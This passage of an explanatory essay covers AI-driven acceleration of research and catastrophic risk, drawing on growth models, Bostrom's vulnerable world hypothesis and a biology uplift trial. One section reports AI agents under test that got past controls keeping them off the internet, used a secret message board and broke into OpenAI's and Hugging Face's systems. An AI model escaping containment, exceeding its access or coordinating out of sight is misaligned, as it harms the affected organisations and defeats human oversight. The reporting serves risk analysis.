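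In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the American economy halves about every 13 years, so the amount of research has to double in that time to keep the economy growing at the same rate.

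Roodman thinks the rising cost of new ideas conflicts with his model less than it appears to. Output pays for machines and people as well as research. If doubling the machines and workers doubles output, then also doubling the technology more than doubles it, so growth in the whole economy can accelerate even as each new idea costs more.

Whether growth accelerates depends on what people do with the extra output. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson argues that in the most plausible models, ideas get harder to find and steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. They fit the fact that growth has not sped up since 1880. But in these models growth accelerates whenever more output leads to more people, as it did for most of history.

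That link no longer holds, because in most of the world people have had fewer children as they grew richer. Even the United Nations' high projection has population growth falling to 0.7% a year by 2100, and MacAskill thinks demographic change could eventually slow economic growth or turn it negative. If nothing replaces population as a source of new researchers, the long acceleration is probably over. The case for a jump is that AI could replace it, since a richer economy can build more computers even if people don't have more children.

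### The intelligence explosion

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

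Good's argument has a gap, because each generation of machines may improve the next by a smaller factor. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of digital researchers who double the performance of the next generation, which then achieves an improvement of only one and a half times. Progress speeds up briefly and then slows. It sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, many times over.

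It helps to put this in symbols. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into AI software so far, and let r be the number of times performance doubles when R doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, new effort arrives in proportion to their performance, and so:

performance ∝ R^r

growth rate of R ∝ R^(r − 1)

This is Roodman's equation again, with r − 1 in place of B, so self-improvement leads to an explosion only if r is above 1. If r is 1.2, each doubling of effort takes about 13% less time than the last and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer and progress slows, even though the systems are still improving themselves.

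MacAskill and Moorhouse report that in several areas of software, doubling the research effort has generally more than doubled performance, but they put the chance of an accelerating loop at only about even. Such a loop would have to level off eventually, but they think it could run a long way first because, by some measures, current language models need roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as people do. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the newsletter Interconnects accepts that AI is making AI research much easier but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff.

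### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main forecast is that AI will greatly speed up research, even without an intelligence explosion. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The number of AI workers can grow about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running an AI system of a given ability falls about tenfold each year while the computing power available to run such systems grows about two and a half times. This hardly affects total research at present, because AI systems can't yet do most of what researchers do. If they come to match the combined output of human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within twenty years, the growth rate of AI workers will become the growth rate of research as a whole.

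Not all of this effort would turn into progress. Easy discoveries come first, which economists call "fishing out", and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's results, which they call "stepping on toes". After allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative case, with no software loop and no further growth in the largest training runs, effort grows fivefold every year. Over a decade it grows about ten million-fold, enough for more than three centuries of progress at the current pace.

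To illustrate such a decade, they compress the last century into ten years. The United States would drop the first atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. People would think no faster than they do now, which is one reason institutions might fail to keep up.

One difficulty is that research takes more than thinking. Someone has to build the pilot plant, and a drug trial has to wait for patients to recover or die. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI systems could design much better experiments, get more out of old data and use simulations in many fields. They add that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics or computer science could offset slow ones in particle physics. Even with these delays, they think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

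The point about averages is weaker than it looks, because an average doesn't show which technologies would speed up, and that is what matters most to anyone worried about a dangerous transition. A century's worth of mathematics in ten years would be remarkable, but it would not bring a century's worth of vaccines or weapons. The paper also predicts an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. This would remove some of the physical limits, but it depends on robots becoming far more dexterous than they were in 2025.

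Such a jump in growth would be easy to recognise. In Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson reports that his colleague Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by about 20% to 30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. Output has not yet grown that fast, so evidence of a speed-up has to come from the progress of AI itself.

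### How fast AI is improving

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, contains the most detailed figures that any AI company has released on how much AI contributes to its own development. It also draws on tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could do software tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes. A year later, it could do tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, about 12 hours. Anthropic says this length doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, so progress on this measure is accelerating.

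Anthropic says that models complete tasks of these lengths "reliably", but METR's standard requires success only half the time. METR was also running out of long tasks, so it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, managed tasks of "at least" 16 hours.

The company's internal figures concern AI research more directly:

| Measure | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by its Claude models | From low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Counts code, not its importance |
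| Code merged per engineer per day | Eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Staff estimates of their own output with AI | Median of about four times, among 130 employees | Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower |
| Speeding up a small training program | From about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026 | People set the goal and the test in advance |
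| Choosing a better next step than a researcher did | From 51% to 64% of cases in about five months | Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, and a Claude model was the judge |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training program four times faster, so the models now far exceed people at that narrow task. In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best achievable. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

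Anthropic sells the product it is measuring, and outsiders can't check most of these numbers. The direction is still believable, partly because the company itself points out where its figures are too flattering. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, also described AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies.

The measurements record how well AI systems do particular jobs, but r depends on how much better the next system gets as a result, so they do not show whether the loop meets the condition for an explosion. The work left to people could also limit how much research speeds up. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twenty times faster, and better models could increase that only by taking over some of the remaining 5%. Anthropic says that choosing goals is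 still a human strength and that reviewing code could become the bottleneck. It says the trend might stall for several reasons, including shortages of chips and electricity, but thinks a stall unlikely because none of its measures has levelled off so far.

### Whether adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that faster invention matters less than it seems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and from the spread of those products through society. They argue that technology changes the world mainly through the last of these, which takes decades, and that this would be true however fast AI methods improved.

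A new technology can take decades to raise productivity, as electricity did. Factory owners who bought electric motors saw little benefit at first. They had to rearrange their factories around production lines, give workers more freedom and hire differently, and they learned how only by trying. The gains appeared in productivity statistics nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

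Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts individual behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on statistical methods decades old. They illustrate the reason for caution with a sepsis detection tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of the signs it used was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis.

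Narayanan and Kapoor also think the real world limits how fast AI can learn. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not let them crash millions of times. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down, and learning how a new drug or economic policy works may require experiments on people. Test scores are a misleading guide to how useful AI is in a profession, since the tasks that are easiest to score are seldom the ones that matter most. For example, a model that passes the bar exam may be little use for planning a case.

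"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that adoption figures overstate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old and predate most work by autonomous agents. Adoption figures still don't measure intensity of use, because they count a person who asks a chatbot one question a month the same as a programmer who now leaves all the coding to AI.

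The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, gives the fullest reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, regardless of what hospitals and courts decide. While hospitals were struggling with sepsis software, doctors began consulting ChatGPT on their own, and in one survey 76% said they had used it for clinical decisions. People can use AI much as they would use an assistant, without first reorganizing their workplaces. In response to the slow training of self-driving cars, the group points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few dozen hours or less. This suggests that AI systems need so much experience because they learn inefficiently, which could change.

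The survey of doctors does not really answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, since doctors can use a chatbot without their hospital reorganising around it. The AI Futures Project has a better argument about the AI companies themselves, which are lightly regulated and expert in using AI, and which adopt their own models immediately. It argues that any intelligence explosion would happen inside these companies, before the rest of the economy has to adopt anything. Anthropic's rapid change in how it writes code is good evidence for this part of the reply.

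Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but points out that smooth growth can still be extremely fast. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies such as electricity, which did not help to invent better electricity.

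The dispute is therefore largely about how much a laboratory can achieve without the outside world. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts forecasts in which progress happens inside AI companies with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it depends on feedback from real use. Software can be tested in the laboratory, which is probably why AI has advanced so far in programming, but this success may not carry over to medicine or management. A commenter in an EA Forum discussion, *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, reports that Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked straight out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Coding agents now do something like this for professional programmers, but they test his view in only one trade, the one best suited to AI.

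Computer security gives some support to both sides. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in important software in the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, and that the difficulty then was repairing them quickly enough. Finding the weaknesses took one model and a few users, but repair was slow for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, since many organisations had to act. Governments are slower still, and Amodei (2026) complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. A productivity boom needs millions of adopters while an attack may need only one, so economic growth may stay ordinary for a long time even as particular dangers grow quickly.

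## Why destructive power might outrun control

Faster invention is dangerous only if the means of destruction arrive before the means of controlling them. Russell expected this because he distrusted human motives, and von Neumann expected it because weapons had become too powerful for a planet of Earth's size. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks more narrowly whether some possible technology could wreck any civilisation that discovered it while organised as the world is today.

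### Drawing inventions from an urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls without finding a black one, which he attributes to luck rather than care. They can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

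To show how much luck was involved, Bostrom returns to September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and every explanation would have spread the secret. If the US government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, governments might have responded to the destruction of a few cities by trying to confiscate all glass and batteries, with constant police raids and executions on the spot.

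His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has first moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes.
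- The world has no reliable way of making states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many people and states pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That would be worse than both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined, but humanity could recover from it, so the hypothesis could be true without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom also defines a stricter version that requires one. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis also doesn't specify a date,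 so a black ball drawn in 500 years would make it true without making this century dangerous.

The safe record so far is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that people have drawn 1,000 harmless balls, and that before the first draw they thought every possible share of black balls equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the next m draws will also be harmless:

1,001 / (1,001 + m)

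By this calculation, a thousand safe draws give almost exactly even odds that the next thousand will be safe, and ten thousand give about even odds on ten thousand more. Faster invention makes those draws happen sooner. But the calculation assumes that inventors can't tell what they are about to draw. Bostrom suggests that the balls in his urn have textures that hint at their colour, and physicists did know before 1945 that they were building a bomb.

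### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom uses the battery-and-glass bomb, which he calls "easy nukes", as an example of technology that makes mass destruction too easy for individuals or small groups. The danger depends on how easy an attack is relative to the damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

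A technology can also give powerful states a reason to attack. During the Cold War, each superpower kept nuclear missiles on submarines that the other could not reliably find, so neither could expect to escape retaliation. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. In this "safe first strike" case, the side that attacked first would have survived largely intact, and fear could have led to a war that neither side wanted.

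In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, nobody could cause the disaster alone. He imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, with expected warming of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius. Each person who burned fuel would still gain a little and add almost nothing to the total warming. He thinks it plausible that saving less than 1% of their income would tempt half of the world's people into an action of this kind.

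His last example, "surprising strangelets", requires neither malice nor conflicting interests. A physics experiment starts a reaction that turns ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield about six megatons, and at most eight. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not.

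### Remedies that could bring tyranny

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more closely, and governing states far more firmly. He rejects a halt to all invention as unrealistic, and thinks permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe. Favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones would delay the danger, but would not help where causing destruction remains easier than preventing it.

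Bostrom estimates that changing motives so that half as many people were willing to destroy civilisation would cut the risk from technology that makes destruction easy by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker or thousands. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only if there are enough of them now but half as many would be too few. If the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere across three orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers about 10% of that range. If the range is six orders of magnitude, it covers about 5%.

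That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officials review anything it flags. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. It might catch somebody building a bomb at home, but it would do little about a safe first strike, where the states doing the watching are the danger. He therefore thinks the world would also need an authority that could force states to disarm.

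Each remedy could produce a catastrophe of its own. A government that can stop any small group from making a weapon can also stop its opponents from organising. If a bad ideology or a narrow interest captured a world government, no country would remain outside it as an example of an alternative, and the tyranny might be permanent. Waiting until surveillance on this scale was needed would not be safe either, because it would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Governments would therefore have to build it beforehand and leave it mostly unused, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use it, but does not claim to know how well that would work.

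Bostrom does not say whether these powers would be worth having. They would reduce existential risk only if the chance that someone abuses them permanently is smaller than the chance of a catastrophe that nothing milder could prevent, and he estimates neither chance. He gives one reason for such powers and deliberately leaves most of the reasons against them to others.

### How risk grows with the number of capable people

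Suppose that N people are able to cause a disaster and that each has a probability p of doing so in any year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. For small p:

chance of at least one disaster in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

This is the survival formula again, with Np as the hazard rate. If p is one in a million, the results are:

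| People able to cause a disaster | Average number of disasters a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

Everyone in this table is equally malicious, so the risk grows only because more people have the ability to cause a disaster. The chance of disaster would reach 50% after nearly 700 years if the number of people with that ability stayed at 1,000, but after 33 years if the number doubled every five years.

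The sum depends on how dangerous people are on average, so differences between individuals don't change it. But the average may change as the ability spreads. The first thousand people to have it might be specialists whose employers have checked their backgrounds, while ten million would include people nobody has checked.

The independence assumption matters more, especially in the last row. If there is an even chance that the feared weapon can't work at all, the risk with ten million people is about 50%, and adding more people cannot raise it further. Imitation also breaks the assumption. If one attack inspires others, the same average number of attacks will come in clusters, with more quiet years but much worse bad ones. Bostrom expects imitation after the first attack with an easily made nuclear weapon, and clustering matters there because it would take hundreds of bombs to devastate civilisation.

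Defence reduces the risk by stopping some share d of the attempts:

hazard rate = N · p · (1 − d)

With ten million capable people, stopping 99% of attempts still leaves a 9.5% chance of disaster each year. Defenders would have to stop 99.99% to bring the risk back to the 0.1% in the table's first row. Risk falls only if the share of attempts that gets through shrinks faster than the number of capable people grows. A defence with one weakness that every attacker can use is also far less reliable than its average success rate suggests.

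The same arithmetic applies to people who mean well. If 100 scientists each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous result is safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is over 99%. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. His paper describes how the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s despite a legal challenge from the government. The journalist who wrote the article believed that secrecy helped keep such weapons in production.

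### The Collingridge dilemma

Control can also fail because people learn too late what they needed to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

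Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are an example of destructive power outrunning control. Manufacturers began using these gases in refrigerators around 1930 because they were neither flammable nor toxic. Chemists didn't discover that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer until 1974, and governments took another 13 years to agree on a treaty to limit them.

The Montreal Protocol worked, so the Collingridge dilemma does not always hold. A fairly small number of companies made CFCs, substitutes were available, and the damage built up slowly. A technology that spreads in two years and does its worst damage in the third would leave no time for a similar recovery. Collingridge advised against relying on forecasts of harm and recommended choosing technologies that people can still correct after a mistake. Competition works against this advice because companies gain most when customers find their products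 hard to give up.

### Failures that spread without an attacker

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that a certain type of complexity makes societies fragile, which could cause a global or even existential catastrophe. The EA Forum entry *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* gives the strong form of his claim, that if technology develops indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain to come. Manheim treats this fragility as an example of Bostrom's vulnerable world, but it requires neither a "black ball" technology nor anyone who intends harm.

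Complexity matters because nobody can foresee all the ways the parts of a large system will affect one another. Tight coupling makes this worse because a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while a software fault kept control-room alarms silent. Within hours, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost electricity.

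A simple model shows how quickly such a system can become dangerous. Suppose that each failure causes m further failures on average. If m is below 1, one breakdown leads to an average total of:

1 / (1 − m) failures

That is two failures if m is 0.5, ten if m is 0.9, and a hundred if m is 0.99. Once m reaches 1, a single breakdown can spread through the whole system. On an ordinary day, a network close to that limit may work as well as one far below it, so its managers may have no warning. They also have a reason to move closer to the limit, because a company that cuts its spare stock saves money every year, while much of the cost of a rare breakdown falls on other people.

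It is much harder to show that fragility must keep growing. The 2003 blackout is good evidence that failures can spread a long way, but most people had their electricity back within about two days, and the United States later made reliability standards for the grid compulsory. Connections can also limit the damage, as when a country with a failed harvest buys grain from abroad. Complete collapse would require many systems to fail together and stay down, which has not happened to any modern economy in peacetime.

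### A laboratory trial with novices

The many-actors argument depends on dangerous skills spreading to more people, which causes the most concern in biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). If AI could turn beginners into competent virologists, the number of people with these skills might grow from thousands to millions.

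Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The virus they were asked to produce was harmless. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

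The main test was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were out. Thirty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and the others were experts in biosecurity or virology.

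| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Success assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Median prediction of the 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual success on all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Actual success on growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main result. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed an effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers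 tracked. AI probably gives a modest benefit but is unlikely to give a very large one, at least for these models and these beginners.

AI helped novices far more with biology problems they could solve at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate on such problems as novices without it. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Almost 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Together, the two studies suggest that a lack of practical laboratory skills still held novices back in 2025, while a lack of knowledge no longer did.

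The trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. In METR's post, a co-author of the trial notes that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. This is Collingridge's problem on a short timescale, because a careful experiment takes longer than the interval between models. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year, which he says makes sense only if a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it has already released. He also thinks trials may understate what AI can do, because people are slow to learn how to use it. In this trial, two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine.

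*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that the trial tested the wrong people, since AI will bring experts to a dangerous level before novices. This is a strong point because experts can recognise a bad answer and already have the manual skills. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army laboratory. However, experts are few, and the most frightening cases in the table of many actors arise only with millions of people.

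The forecasters also thought that novices account for only part of the danger. After seeing the results, they lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. According to Parry and colleagues, they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. If novices were the whole danger, a fivefold increase in their chance of success should raise the risk about fivefold, but 0.7% is only a little more than double the forecasters' original estimate of 0.3%.

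### AI agents that escaped from a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their usual safeguards to do so. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and communicated through unauthorised channels. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A highly capable model that OpenAI had not released to the public was mainly responsible.

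OpenAI had the expertise, money and incentive to keep its models inside their test environments, but it missed several earlier signs that they were exploiting security flaws and breaking out, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). No person told the models to attack Hugging Face. In Bostrom's scheme, the incident therefore resembles an accident more than the work of an apocalyptic residual, although competition between companies may have made it more likely.

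The incident also violates the independence assumption, because copies of one model share its flaws. If one copy is disposed to break out, many others probably are too, and they can work together. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found that the agents had used a secret message board to carry out the attack. A large number of independent people makes at least one disaster likely, but the danger with copies of a model is that nothing happens for a long time and then many of them misbehave together.

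The incident is limited evidence about catastrophe. The models were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and the harm was small compared with anything Bostrom calls devastation. The public record is also incomplete. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two outside groups to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Most of what is known about the missed warnings of earlier weeks therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

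### Whether defence keeps pace with attack

Defenders have a good record with earlier technologies. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people in the 20th century alone. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knew, no terrorist group had ever had one. Governments had no shield against missiles and managed this mainly by guarding the materials and threatening retaliation, so controlling a weapon doesn't always require a technology that can stop it.

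People who wanted to cause mass destruction have also been bad at it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but failed in its attempts to make biological weapons. It turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people in a 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Planning, secrecy and teamwork are difficult, and better technical advice removes only some of the difficulty.

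However, this record is too short to be very reassuring. Suppose that 30,000 people have been able to cause a biological catastrophe for the past 20 years. Even if each had a one in 200,000 chance of causing one each year, there would still be about a 5% chance that none would have occurred. The record therefore can't establish that each person's yearly chance is as low as one in a million, and even that would be far too high if ten million people had the capability.

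A better argument for defence is that new tools help both sides, and may eventually help the defender more. The researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that growing investment by both sides can favour attack at first and defence later. Software shows how this could happen. Imagine a program with 100 flaws, and suppose that the attacker and the defender each find the same share q of them, independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed:

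usable flaws = 100 · q · (1 − q)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If each finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker has nine that the defender missed. At 50% the attacker has 25, at 90% nine, and at 99% only one. As both sides' tools improve, the program therefore becomes more dangerous and then much safer. This assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find, but Anthropic's experience with Project Glasswing showed that AI can already find weaknesses faster than people can fix them.

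Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. A software company can send the same repair to every customer overnight, but nobody can immunise a billion people that quickly. Some defences, such as masks and better air filters, work against almost any airborne germ, so defenders don't have to guess which one an attacker will choose. Vaccines, however, usually have to match the disease. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and the first vaccines to complete large trials reached the public that December. This was extraordinarily fast, but the disease had already killed more than 1.5 million people.

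Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable. Even if defence eventually wins, though, there can be a dangerous period first. The danger depends on how long defenders take and how much damage an attacker can do in the meantime. An engineered virus that spread faster than Covid-19 and killed a larger share of the people it infected could do far more damage in the same eleven months.

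## How high the danger has been and is judged to be

People have faced natural dangers long enough to put an upper limit on the risk from them, but they have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years and with capable AI for far less. Most of the available figures for these newer dangers are the opinions of informed people, whose estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 range from 1% to 19%.

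### The natural baseline

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) infers a limit on the natural risk of extinction from how long humanity has already lasted. This method covers every natural hazard at once, whereas adding up the known ones, such as asteroids and volcanoes, would miss any that nobody has thought of. Humanity's long history is evidence against a high constant hazard rate, because such a rate would make surviving this long very improbable.

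| Record of survival | Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of lasting that long at this risk |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in a million |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 10 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 10 |

Later writers often quote the figure of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 per century, but it is the least secure of the three. It counts the survival of earlier human species as part of our own record, and it rules out higher rates only because they would have made survival for that long a one in ten chance or less.

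A species has to last long enough to develop science before any of its members can ask this question, so a long history might show only that the people asking are lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias in several ways and found that it was usually small. If species like ours typically died out within 1,000 years, the few that developed science would mostly have done so unusually fast and would have short histories. When the researchers treated the arrival of science as a single chance event, correcting for the bias less than doubled the limits.

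The exception is a model in which science always takes a fixed time to develop, say 200,000 years. Every scientist would then look back on at least 200,000 years of human survival, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so the timing can't have been very rigid.

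Other evidence is consistent with a low natural risk. The highest extinction rate cited for mammals is about one species in 560,000 each year. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may be much more frequent, but archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe one of the past two million years, which happened about 74,000 years ago.

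The calculation doesn't apply to dangers that our ancestors never faced, because it assumes that the risk has stayed the same or fallen. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years without nuclear weapons is no evidence about whether it will survive with them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit. Both inputs are guesses, but they show that a man-made danger could exceed all the natural ones combined even if it had only a small chance of causing extinction.

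The limit on natural extinction risk is still useful for judging dangers that are only partly natural. For example, air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed in one valley. Someone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from such a disease at more than 1 in 1,000 has to believe that modern conditions have made the risk at least 14 times higher.

### What 80 years without nuclear war prove

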